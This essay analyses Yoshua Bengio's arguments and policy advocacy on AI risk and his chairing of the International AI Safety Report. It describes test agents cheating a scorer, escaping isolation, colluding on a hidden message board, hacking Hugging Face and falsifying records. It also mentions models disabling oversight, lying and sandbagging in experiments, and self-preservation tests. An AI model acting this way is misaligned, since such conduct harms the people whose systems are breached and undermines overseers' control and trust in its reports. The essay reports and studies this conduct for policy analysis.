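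Some critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny and the losses need not be infinite. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing harm on the level of human extinction. He accepts that such figures are subjective and cannot determine policy alone. He also distinguishes unlikely events from uncertain ones, and thinks it is sensible to investigate a scenario that is plausible but whose details are unclear.

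Precaution could also delay medical advances, and fear of extinction could give a government an excuse for mass surveillance. Bengio would rather see cancer cured a little later than risk everyone's life or freedom. He opposes a surveillance state on principle and because he expects authoritarian rulers to put their own power before safety. However, the precautionary principle does not determine how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, and neither the FAQ nor the 2024 essay gives a figure.

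People have also asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it would "suck all the air out of the room" and leave less attention for the harm AI already does to human rights. Luccioni's objection about priorities is similar. Bengio replies that nobody ignores future sea-level rise just because climate change is already causing droughts. He adds that the same audits and regulators could deal with both kinds of harm, and in 2023 he thought that publicity about extinction was speeding up regulation overall. But even if one law covers both, a regulator with a small staff still has to choose what to examine first. The criticism is a reason to watch those choices, but it does not make loss of control any less likely.

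### What the 2026 incidents showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

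The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

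These findings strongly support Bengio's premise about unintended goals. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and their instructions ruled out shortcuts. OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced it. This is close to the mechanism Bengio describes. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part and described the attack as unethical.

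The evidence on instrumental goals is mixed. The agents collected passwords and access that could be useful for many purposes, and some stopped working on their own tasks to gain capabilities for the group. But Wijk and colleagues also found agents that risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. That is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for individual survival, although several of these agents believed they had already failed and had little to lose. As evidence of self-preservation, Bengio instead cites tests in which a model learns that a new version will replace it. He attributes the agents' collaboration to their overlapping goals. OpenAI thinks the collaboration came from training in which it rewarded agents for working together on shared tasks.

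Bengio made a stronger claim about concealment than the investigators did. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the agents "altered their answers to hide their cheating". Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, but every case they noticed was a small test. When agents gave a reason for wanting to change the records, it was to deceive the scorer rather than people. The investigators could have missed more serious cases because they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

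Similar behaviour has appeared at other developers. According to a Newsday column from August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute stopped a test after one of Anthropic's Claude models lied while attempting a difficult task. The institute had removed the model's guardrails and reported that deception had "emerged as a byproduct". In a separate study, it found that every new model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reported cheating among Google DeepMind agents working on mathematics, and described another message board used by OpenAI agents. He worries that such channels make it easier for agents to develop misaligned goals together.

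The July attack did not cause irreversible harm. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers and later to one of OpenAI's own. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had locked the agents out by then, and OpenAI began stopping the remaining tests. OpenAI had left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. It later found that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a follow-up test, the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

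That result gives some support to LeCun's view that engineers can add safeguards as problems appear. Bengio expects such incidents to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change the principles they use to train the most advanced models. OpenAI's test could not settle this because it measured safeguards only on existing models and one kind of task.

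## Warning the public and pressing for laws

Since March 2023 Bengio has repeatedly asked governments to control frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. He has signed open letters, testified to the US Senate, helped draft European rules and addressed the UN Security Council. The European Union now imposes binding duties on developers of these systems, and California has enacted a narrower version of a bill he supported. The US Congress had not acted by 23 November 2026, when Rubenstein argued in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) that this left an opening for the states.

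| Date | Intervention | Bengio's role | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Signatory | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | No leading laboratory paused |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Signatory | Make extinction risk a global priority | Wide publicity |
| July 2023 | US Senate hearing | Witness | Licences, audits, bans, a treaty | No federal law |
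| October 2023, May 2024 | *Managing extreme AI risks* | First of 25 authors | Developers must show that risks are acceptable | Voluntary company commitments |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Public supporter | Safety plans and audits for the costliest models | Veto, then a narrower law |
| September 2024 to July 2025 | EU code of practice | Chair of one of four working groups | Detailed safety measures | Most leading developers signed |
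| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Signatory | Prohibition until two conditions hold | No federal ban in the US |
| 2025–2026 | Compulsory liability insurance | Advocate | Developers must insure against harm | Insurers were retreating from AI |
| September 2026 | UN Security Council | Speaker | Licences and proof of safety | The US and China remained divided |
| October 2026 | Letter to company staff | Author | Leave frontier companies | Too early to judge |
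| Autumn 2026 | Independent audits | Advocate | Make them mandatory | A voluntary declaration in Paris |

### Letters and testimony in 2023

The signatories of the pause letter wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to a six-month pause, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). Researchers would use the pause to write safety protocols. At a press conference covered in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, Bengio said that powerful tools could have negative uses and that society was not ready for them.

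A laboratory that paused alone would have fallen behind its rivals, so the plan depended on the moratorium, and few legislatures can pass a law that fast. In his April post, Bengio compared the effort to climate campaigning, where a step can be worth taking even if it falls short. He also suspected that many people at the companies wanted regulation, because the less cautious firms had gained an advantage since ChatGPT.

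The Statement on AI Risk, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it along with Bengio and Hinton. They could all sign because it proposes no policy, which also means it commits them to no particular law. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at it carefully. That November Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, which led to the scientific report that Bengio chairs. Sunak's response doesn't show that the statement caused the summit.

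Bengio set out a full programme on 25 July 2023 before a Senate subcommittee. Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified with him, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Bengio identified four conditions for an AI system to cause major harm and proposed ways to act on each:

- **Access.** Someone has to be able to run the system, so companies and people who work with very capable systems would need licences.
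- **Misalignment.** Its goals have to be harmful, so independent auditors would test it and governments would ban powerful systems that were not convincingly safe.
- **Intellectual power.** It has to be clever enough, so developers would register systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
- **Scope of action.** It has to be able to affect the world, so rules would limit its use of the internet and other tools.

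Bengio wanted criminal law to enforce the prohibitions, and he wanted AI to receive more scrutiny than drugs, transport or nuclear power. He proposed that countries agree on minimum standards in a treaty, supported by a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and use trade barriers to press other countries to comply. He also asked for strict requirements or bans on highly advanced systems trained in ways that could give rise to new goals, such as reinforcement learning, until there was clear evidence that they were safe. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training models to reason, so laws that followed this advice strictly might have blocked much of the progress of the next three years.

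Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency (Godsoe, *US Senate pt. II*). The next day Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (Glenn, 2023, *The need for AGI regulation*). Congress did not create the agency, but in October President Biden signed an executive order that made developers report very large training runs, a requirement similar to the registration Bengio had requested. The Trump administration reversed the order (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*).

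### Putting the burden of proof on developers

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that developers should have to prove their systems safe, because testers can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A model may fail at a dangerous task during testing, then succeed after a small change to its instructions or training. A regulator who had to prove danger before acting would therefore miss some of the worst cases.

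Their alternative was the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that risks stay within set limits. Aviation and medical-device companies already use safety cases. For AI, governments would set the limits. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot copy itself to another company's servers. The developer would have to say what result would disprove this, run the tests and let outside experts examine them. It would be liable if the claim later proved false.

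To address disagreement about the pace of progress, the paper also proposes strict requirements that would start automatically when AI systems reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed. Someone who expects slow progress has little reason to object to such a law, because they would expect most of it never to apply. Governments would also have to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems or halt their development. Bengio and his co-authors asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

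*Science* published the paper on 20 May 2024. The next day, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for severe risks and explain what they would do if they reached them. These promises resembled the paper's "if-then" commitments. Anthropic had published a policy of that kind in September 2023, a month before the preprint, so the companies didn't need Bengio for the idea. He and his co-authors may still have made it harder for them to refuse.

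### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an independent auditor each year. The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules, and the largest penalties were for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to the public.

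In August, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill, which they considered a minimum. The bill was much weaker than the programme Bengio had proposed to the Senate and did not include licences. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it or raised serious objections, as did LeCun. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that it would harm universities and open-source developers, who share their models for others to modify. Bengio replied in the same magazine, pointing to the $100 million threshold. This did not fully answer Li, because small firms and universities build on open models that companies such as Meta pay to train. Those users would suffer if Meta stopped releasing its models for fear of liability.

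Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a threshold based on size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security.

It is hard to judge Bengio's advocacy by this result. Wiener had written the bill before Bengio campaigned for it, and several organisations sponsored it. Support from famous scientists may have helped it pass the legislature despite industry opposition, but so may its modest scope. The outcome then depended on Newsom alone. If he had signed the bill, Bengio's letter would seem to have contributed to its success, although Bengio would have done the same work.

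After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's annual audits and shutdown requirement. The campaign for SB 1047 probably helped make this law possible. Bengio was part of that campaign, but nobody can say how much his involvement contributed to SB 53.

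### The EU code of practice

Bengio had a more direct role in Europe. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in general terms and calls for a code of practice to supply the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who follow it have a recognised way to show they comply with the law.

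In September 2024 the European Commission's AI Office appointed Bengio to chair the working group on technical measures for reducing risk, one of the groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The other groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, and companies' internal governance. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the consultations, and the drafters published three drafts before the final code on 10 July 2025.

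The code's safety chapter requires developers to examine four named risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, describe their safeguards and report to the AI Office. They must usually bring in independent evaluators too, but are exempt if, for instance, they cannot find qualified ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

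The code is a success for the kind of regulation Bengio supports, but Europe would have had one without him. The European Parliament and the member states had agreed on the duties and ordered the code before the AI Office appointed him. The attention to loss of control also predates his appointment, since the Act's preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. He could still shape details, such as what counts as an adequate safeguard. But comparing the drafts would not show which changes came from him, because other chairs, companies and officials were also pressing for changes.

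Bengio may have had more influence earlier, though less directly. European negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, after a year in which he and others had put catastrophic risk in the news. ChatGPT would have drawn the negotiators' attention to such models anyway. Bengio seems to deserve some credit for what the code's safety chapter contains, but much less for its existence. The code also falls well short of his demands, because it lets developers set their own risk limits and does not require them to have a licence.

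### From prohibition to insurance

In October 2025 Bengio and Hinton supported a ban on developing superintelligence. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* gives two conditions for lifting it: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Other supporters included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*.

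The statement's broad support made it politically interesting, but legislators would have to work out how to apply it. AI researchers have never agreed on how dangerous superintelligence is, so a consensus that it is safe could take decades. The public's consent could mean an opinion poll, a referendum or an act of parliament. Regulators would also have to recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it. They might fall back on a measure such as computing power, but then Newsom's objection to SB 1047 would apply again.

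Bengio also asked for less drastic measures. In London that November, he called state investment in research on AI risk the "most important project for the future of humanity" (Hersey, 2025, *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*). He wanted governments to demand that developers be more open about how they manage risk, and to give them incentives to take it seriously.

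Compulsory liability insurance is one such incentive. An insurer that may have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect its client and charge more for careless work. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The premium has to cover at least the expected loss of $10 million a year. Safeguards that halved the chance would cut that loss to $5 million, so the company would save money by adopting them if they cost less than the reduction in its premium. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how precautions that earn lower premiums can become standard practice across an industry.

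This incentive is weakest for the disasters that worry Bengio most. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. If cover stops at $10 billion, the insurer pays the same whether the damage is $10 billion or $1 trillion, so the premium doesn't reflect damage above the cap. The article proposes making up for this with punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation.

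Insurers also have to be willing to sell the cover, and CSIS found them pulling back from covering AI. If no insurer offered the policy a law required, the law would amount to a ban, unless governments took on part of the risk. The United States did something similar for nuclear power. Operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and the law limits their liability beyond that. Such a limit makes insurance possible but leaves the public to bear the largest losses.

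### The appeals of 2026

That July Bengio broadened his case to the economic effects of AI, signing a letter that four economists had organised. According to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026), more than 200 others signed it, including over a dozen Nobel laureates. They wanted policymakers to build incentives and institutions that steer AI towards public benefit. In a separate statement, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Bengio warned that market forces alone risked "leaving most citizens behind". He also co-wrote an article for *The Economist* with Lessig, his ally on SB 1047.

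The attack on Hugging Face then gave him recent evidence of loss of control. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). On 23 September, Bengio opened the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France had convened the meeting, according to Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026).

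Bengio told the Council that developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before deploying it. He said they should also report all security incidents, hold a licence and carry liability insurance. He also asked for a common definition of AI incidents, so that different companies' reports could be compared.

Proving that a system is safe to train is much harder than proving that it is safe to deploy, because the developer has no finished model to test and must predict what it will be able to do. In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues had listed better ways to predict a model's abilities before training among the research still needed. If regulators applied his demand strictly, they might have to stop companies from training much stronger models until those methods improved.

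OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Amodei also warned the Council of the dangers. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. But the US and China disagreed about whether AI needed global rules, and either can veto a binding resolution. According to Kornbluh, President Trump said in China that the US opposes "anything to control" the technology.

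In his 8 October letter to the staff of frontier AI companies, Bengio wrote that governments were not on track to regulate sufficiently, even though the companies were asking them to. He urged researchers who put safety first to leave, arguing that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their company's aim of releasing the next model. He also rejected the argument that the US has to reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that only it would use such AI morally.

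Bengio acknowledged that these researchers have information and resources that outsiders lack, which is the main argument for staying. If the most careful people leave, the companies may continue with fewer employees who would object to a dangerous decision or report it. The *Science* paper called for legal protection for whistleblowers, who can only reveal what they have seen. The departures would outweigh this loss only if they slowed the companies down or made safety research elsewhere much more productive. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, since he invited the same researchers to join LawZero and similar groups.

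That autumn Bengio called for mandatory independent audits of frontier AI, which he had first requested in 2023. By then California and dozens of countries also wanted such audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities, Warns of ‘Real Risks’* (2026) reported that, according to President Emmanuel Macron, about 50 participants in talks in Paris had supported independent public assessments of advanced models.

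The declaration that followed in November, the Paris Call, was softer. Six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained the declaration was too weak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

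Even an audit that satisfied the law might miss a model's dangers. The *Science* paper called for auditors to have on-site access from the start of development, which would let them examine a model's internal workings and retrain it slightly to bring out hidden abilities. With less access, they could mostly just observe how the model answered their questions, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Krywko (2026) explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them.

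### Have his demands hardened?

Bengio's demands grew tougher mostly between March and July 2023, when he went from calling for a six-month pause to calling for licences, criminal penalties and a treaty. His later proposals add little to that list apart from compulsory insurance and public consent to superintelligence. SB 1047 and the EU code were both milder than his demands. He supported what legislators might pass while continuing to ask for more, as campaigners normally do.

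The clearest change is in what would happen when nobody knows whether a system is safe. In the *Science* paper, the strictest measures would take effect only after warning signs or particular abilities appeared. The 2025 statement would ban superintelligence from the start, and supporters of the technology would have to show that the ban should end. At the Security Council, Bengio applied similar reasoning to the training of frontier systems generally.

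He also became less patient with the companies. In April 2023 he described them as caught in a competition that many of their own staff wanted regulators to calm. In September 2026 he told the Council that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and replied, "They can." Both descriptions may be partly right, since a company can slow down alone but is at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on.

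Some of his positions are hard to reconcile. The Montréal Declaration, which he helped write in 2018, favoured open AI research, with an exception for dangerous algorithms. In the Senate he proposed restricting the source code and trained versions of advanced models to licence holders, which would make restriction the norm for the most capable systems. He also asked that every social media and email account belong to someone who had registered in person with an identity document. That would make it harder for AI systems to run many fake accounts, but it would also give governments a powerful means of tracking people, and he has said he opposes a surveillance state.

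Bengio's statements also conflict on how much risk to allow. The *Science* paper proposes safety cases that would keep risks "within acceptable limits". In the October 2026 letter, he summed up what he, Altman and Amodei had told the Council as "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Regulators accept a small risk of disaster when they license aircraft and nuclear plants, because otherwise they could not license any. Taken literally, Bengio's sentence would deny every frontier system the licence he proposes. It makes more sense as rhetoric, and a regulator would still need a limit, which the *Science* paper left governments to set.

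### Alarmism and help for large companies

Critics have accused Bengio and his fellow signatories of alarmism since the first letters. Human Rights Watch argued in 2023 that scientists should focus on the known risks of AI instead of speculative ones. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that some of those raising the alarm had invested billions of dollars in AI companies.

Bengio replies with his argument for precaution. According to GZERO Media, he also thinks people exaggerate his disagreement with LeCun, because both accept that the danger is possible and differ over when it might come and whether industry can contain it. But those questions determine policy, since someone who thinks the danger is distant and that engineers can handle it has little reason to support licences now.

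At the Security Council, Bengio answered the suspicion that the companies' warnings were a "marketing stunt" by saying that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. This is a good reply to people who doubt the incidents. But he also called the dangers "real and imminent", and the incidents do not show that a catastrophe is close. He acknowledged in the same speech that the future was uncertain and debated. His account of the agents hiding their cheating also went further than the investigators' findings, and critics can fairly cite this against him.

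Critics also argue that strict rules protect the largest companies. If a licence, audits and legal advice cost $10 million a year, they would add 10 per cent to the costs of a developer that spends $100 million a year, but only 0.1 per cent to the costs of one that spends $10 billion. The larger company may welcome the law because it keeps competitors out. This suspicion grew when the chief executives of AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk.

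Bengio has tried to address the problem in his proposals. The *Science* paper would spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. In the Senate he asked that a substantial fraction of licensed organisations be required to spread the benefits, through public funding or goals that serve the public good. These measures would protect people who use or study modest systems. They would do less for a new company trying to build a frontier model, which would face the full burden of the rules. Bengio accepts some of that burden because he wants fewer organisations to try building such models without adequate safeguards.

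OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which they would have had little reason to do if the bill had mainly served large companies. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, but companies can oppose one law and still gain from another. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast, and recommends using existing laws.

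That motive would be a reason to check which kind of slowdown the companies support, though it wouldn't make a slowdown a bad idea. An agreed pause would cut their costs and could preserve their lead. Bengio's proposals would require them to buy insurance, let auditors in and prove that a model is safe before training it, or else lose the product.

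## Chairing the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a regular review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that can perform many kinds of task. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio has chaired the project since it began in November 2023. The report makes no policy recommendations, though Bengio calls for licences and bans elsewhere.

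### A mandate from Bletchley Park

Bengio had already called for a body of this kind. In an autumn 2023 interview, published by Obsolete as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he said he wanted one organisation to summarise AI research for governments, another to coordinate national rules and a third to do joint safety research. His model for the first was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published science for decision-makers but does no research itself. He noted that it was "fairly cheap".

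At Britain's AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the participating countries agreed to support a scientific report on AI safety. Thirty nations, including the United States and China, then nominated experts to advise on it. A group of academics probably couldn't have won that support alone. But the British hosts had chosen whom to invite, and most countries were absent. The agreement also wasn't a treaty, so any government could leave later without breaking a legal commitment.

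Britain appointed Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*. He already sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, according to the UK government's notice about the project. Researchers and ministers were likely to read a report with his name on it. But by then he had signed two open letters about AI risk and asked the US Senate for strict controls, so the person responsible for weighing the evidence had taken a public side. A chair without a known position would have looked more neutral, though few scientists of his standing had stayed out of the debate.

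The British government also supplied most of the secretariat, the staff who organise drafting and review. For the 2026 edition, nine of them worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Because Britain provided the staff immediately, the first version was ready six months after the summit. The project therefore depends on one government, which also owns the copyright.

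The AI Security Institute also does its own research, which the report cites. The 2026 report's chapter on loss of control uses the institute's tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers. The conflict of interest is minor, since few other organisations run such tests. Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

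### Who writes the report and who can change it

The UK government published the process rules in February 2024, in its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They require the writers to review existing literature and to follow a publicly known process, except where governments need to protect confidential or classified information. The government said that the practice of bodies such as the IPCC had inspired its principles.

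*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the current process for producing the report. A team of more than 30 people, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, writes the text. Specialists outside the team read early drafts. The writers then combine the chapters and send the full draft to senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept.

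The report's senior advisers disagree about AI. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share many of Bengio's fears, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims of rapid AI progress. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the report's writers. Their presence makes it harder for Bengio to present his own opinion as the consensus.

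Panel members come from varied backgrounds. In 2025, China's nominee worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan's at Sony and the United States' at the Department of Commerce. Members' feedback is limited to technical matters, and taking part does not mean that they or their governments endorse a policy. Members also promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's page on the panel's membership, *International AI Safety Report*.

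The IPCC gives governments much more power. Their delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line, which is slow and lets a determined government hold out for weaker wording. But no government can easily disown the summary afterwards, because its delegates accepted every sentence. The organisers of the AI report chose speed and independence. No government can remove an unwelcome finding, but nominating a panel member does not mean that a government has agreed to any of the findings.

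One possible compromise is the advisory council that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed for a separate UN panel. The council could change a report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed, so no single country could block a sentence, though a large bloc could still rewrite it.

Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the International AI Safety Report, while the writers jointly have full discretion over its content. This arrangement avoids deadlock and makes clear who answers for mistakes. It also requires readers to trust him to treat opposing evidence fairly. Each edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent his views.

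In a note to the interim edition, Bengio explained that he had excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest. He acknowledged that they had produced most of the recent advances and much of the research on reducing risks, and invited them to contribute to the next edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them as a reviewer in 2026. In the reference lists, an asterisk marks both research published by AI companies and preprints with at least half their authors at such companies, so readers can see where a conclusion depends on developers' accounts of their own products.

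The ban on policy recommendations helps keep governments with very different laws in the same project, though it also gives ministers less help. For example, the 2026 edition warns that safety tests before release have become less reliable, but it does not advise ministers on whether that justifies delaying a model. The writers still make judgements that affect policy when they choose which risks to cover and how much weight to give each study.

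### The editions and what changed between them

The report has appeared in one interim and two full editions, with two shorter updates in late 2025.

| Edition | Published | Experts | Countries on the panel | Next summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | 75 | 30 | Seoul |
| First full | 29 January 2025 | 96 | 30 | Paris |
| Second full | 3 February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 | Delhi |

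The European Union and the United Nations nominated panel members for all three editions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also nominated members for the first full edition.

That edition was partly out of date by the time it was published. Bengio, Fox and colleagues (2025) finished writing *International AI Safety Report* on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced test results for o3, which did much better than its predecessors in programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on one reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to interpret all the risk assessments with this in mind.

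To keep up with advances in AI, the team began publishing Key Updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced the first in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), arguing that people get used to new abilities so quickly that they misjudge the rate of change. That update, published in October, covered capabilities and their effect on risk. A second, in November, covered risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled during 2025, but how well the frameworks worked was still uncertain.

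The report's explanation of AI progress changed most between editions. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024), attributed recent advances mainly to developers using ever more resources. By October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put more weight on methods applied after a model's initial training. Developers were using reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions and letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before answering. This matters to regulators because computing thresholds like the one in California's SB 1047 miss progress that doesn't require larger training runs.

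The findings about agents changed too. The May 2024 report found that agents had only very limited abilities. The October update reported that the best systems could complete software tasks that take a person more than two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier, though they succeeded only half the time. The 2026 edition's figure is lower, at about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes, because it covers only tasks that agents complete reliably. The half-hour figure would matter more to an employer, but the two-hour figure may be more relevant for assessing the risk of an attack, because an attacker can often try again after failing.

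The 2026 report had better evidence on jobs than the interim edition, which had relied on early studies, including one that found less work and lower earnings for freelance writers after ChatGPT's release. By 2026, national studies from Denmark and the United States had found no clear effect on total employment, but several other studies had found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. These results suggest that stable total employment can hide losses for particular groups.

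### How the editions treat loss of control

The interim report, published in May 2024, concluded that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control because their abilities were too limited. Experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. The report said this disagreement was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for estimating the probability.

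Much of the evidence then was mathematical. Researchers had shown that many idealised agents would gather resources and avoid deactivation. Bengio makes the same argument in his own work on instrumental goals. The report noted that most of these results assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can influence the goals of real models. It described the evidence from more realistic settings as weak. It also said that some newer models were easier to control than older ones because of better tools for training and oversight.

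The interim edition was similarly cautious about the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Bengio had signed. It cited the statement as evidence of concern among researchers, but noted that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control and that scientists' opinions could not replace research. This is some of the best evidence that Bengio did not use the report to argue his own case.

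The first full edition introduced a distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human control. In the passive kind, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer exercise control effectively. A government could prevent the first kind and still end up with the second. The 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, while a chapter on human autonomy covers some of the passive kind.

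By October 2025, the International AI Safety Report could cite a few experimental studies in which models recognised a test and gave answers that misled the people running it. Most of this evidence came from laboratories, and the report described its implications for systems in ordinary use as uncertain.

The 2026 edition has a fuller analysis, organised around three conditions for loss of control. A system needs sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. In one experiment on abilities, a model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when researchers asked about it. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers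 for copies of themselves, and agents lost track of long tasks.

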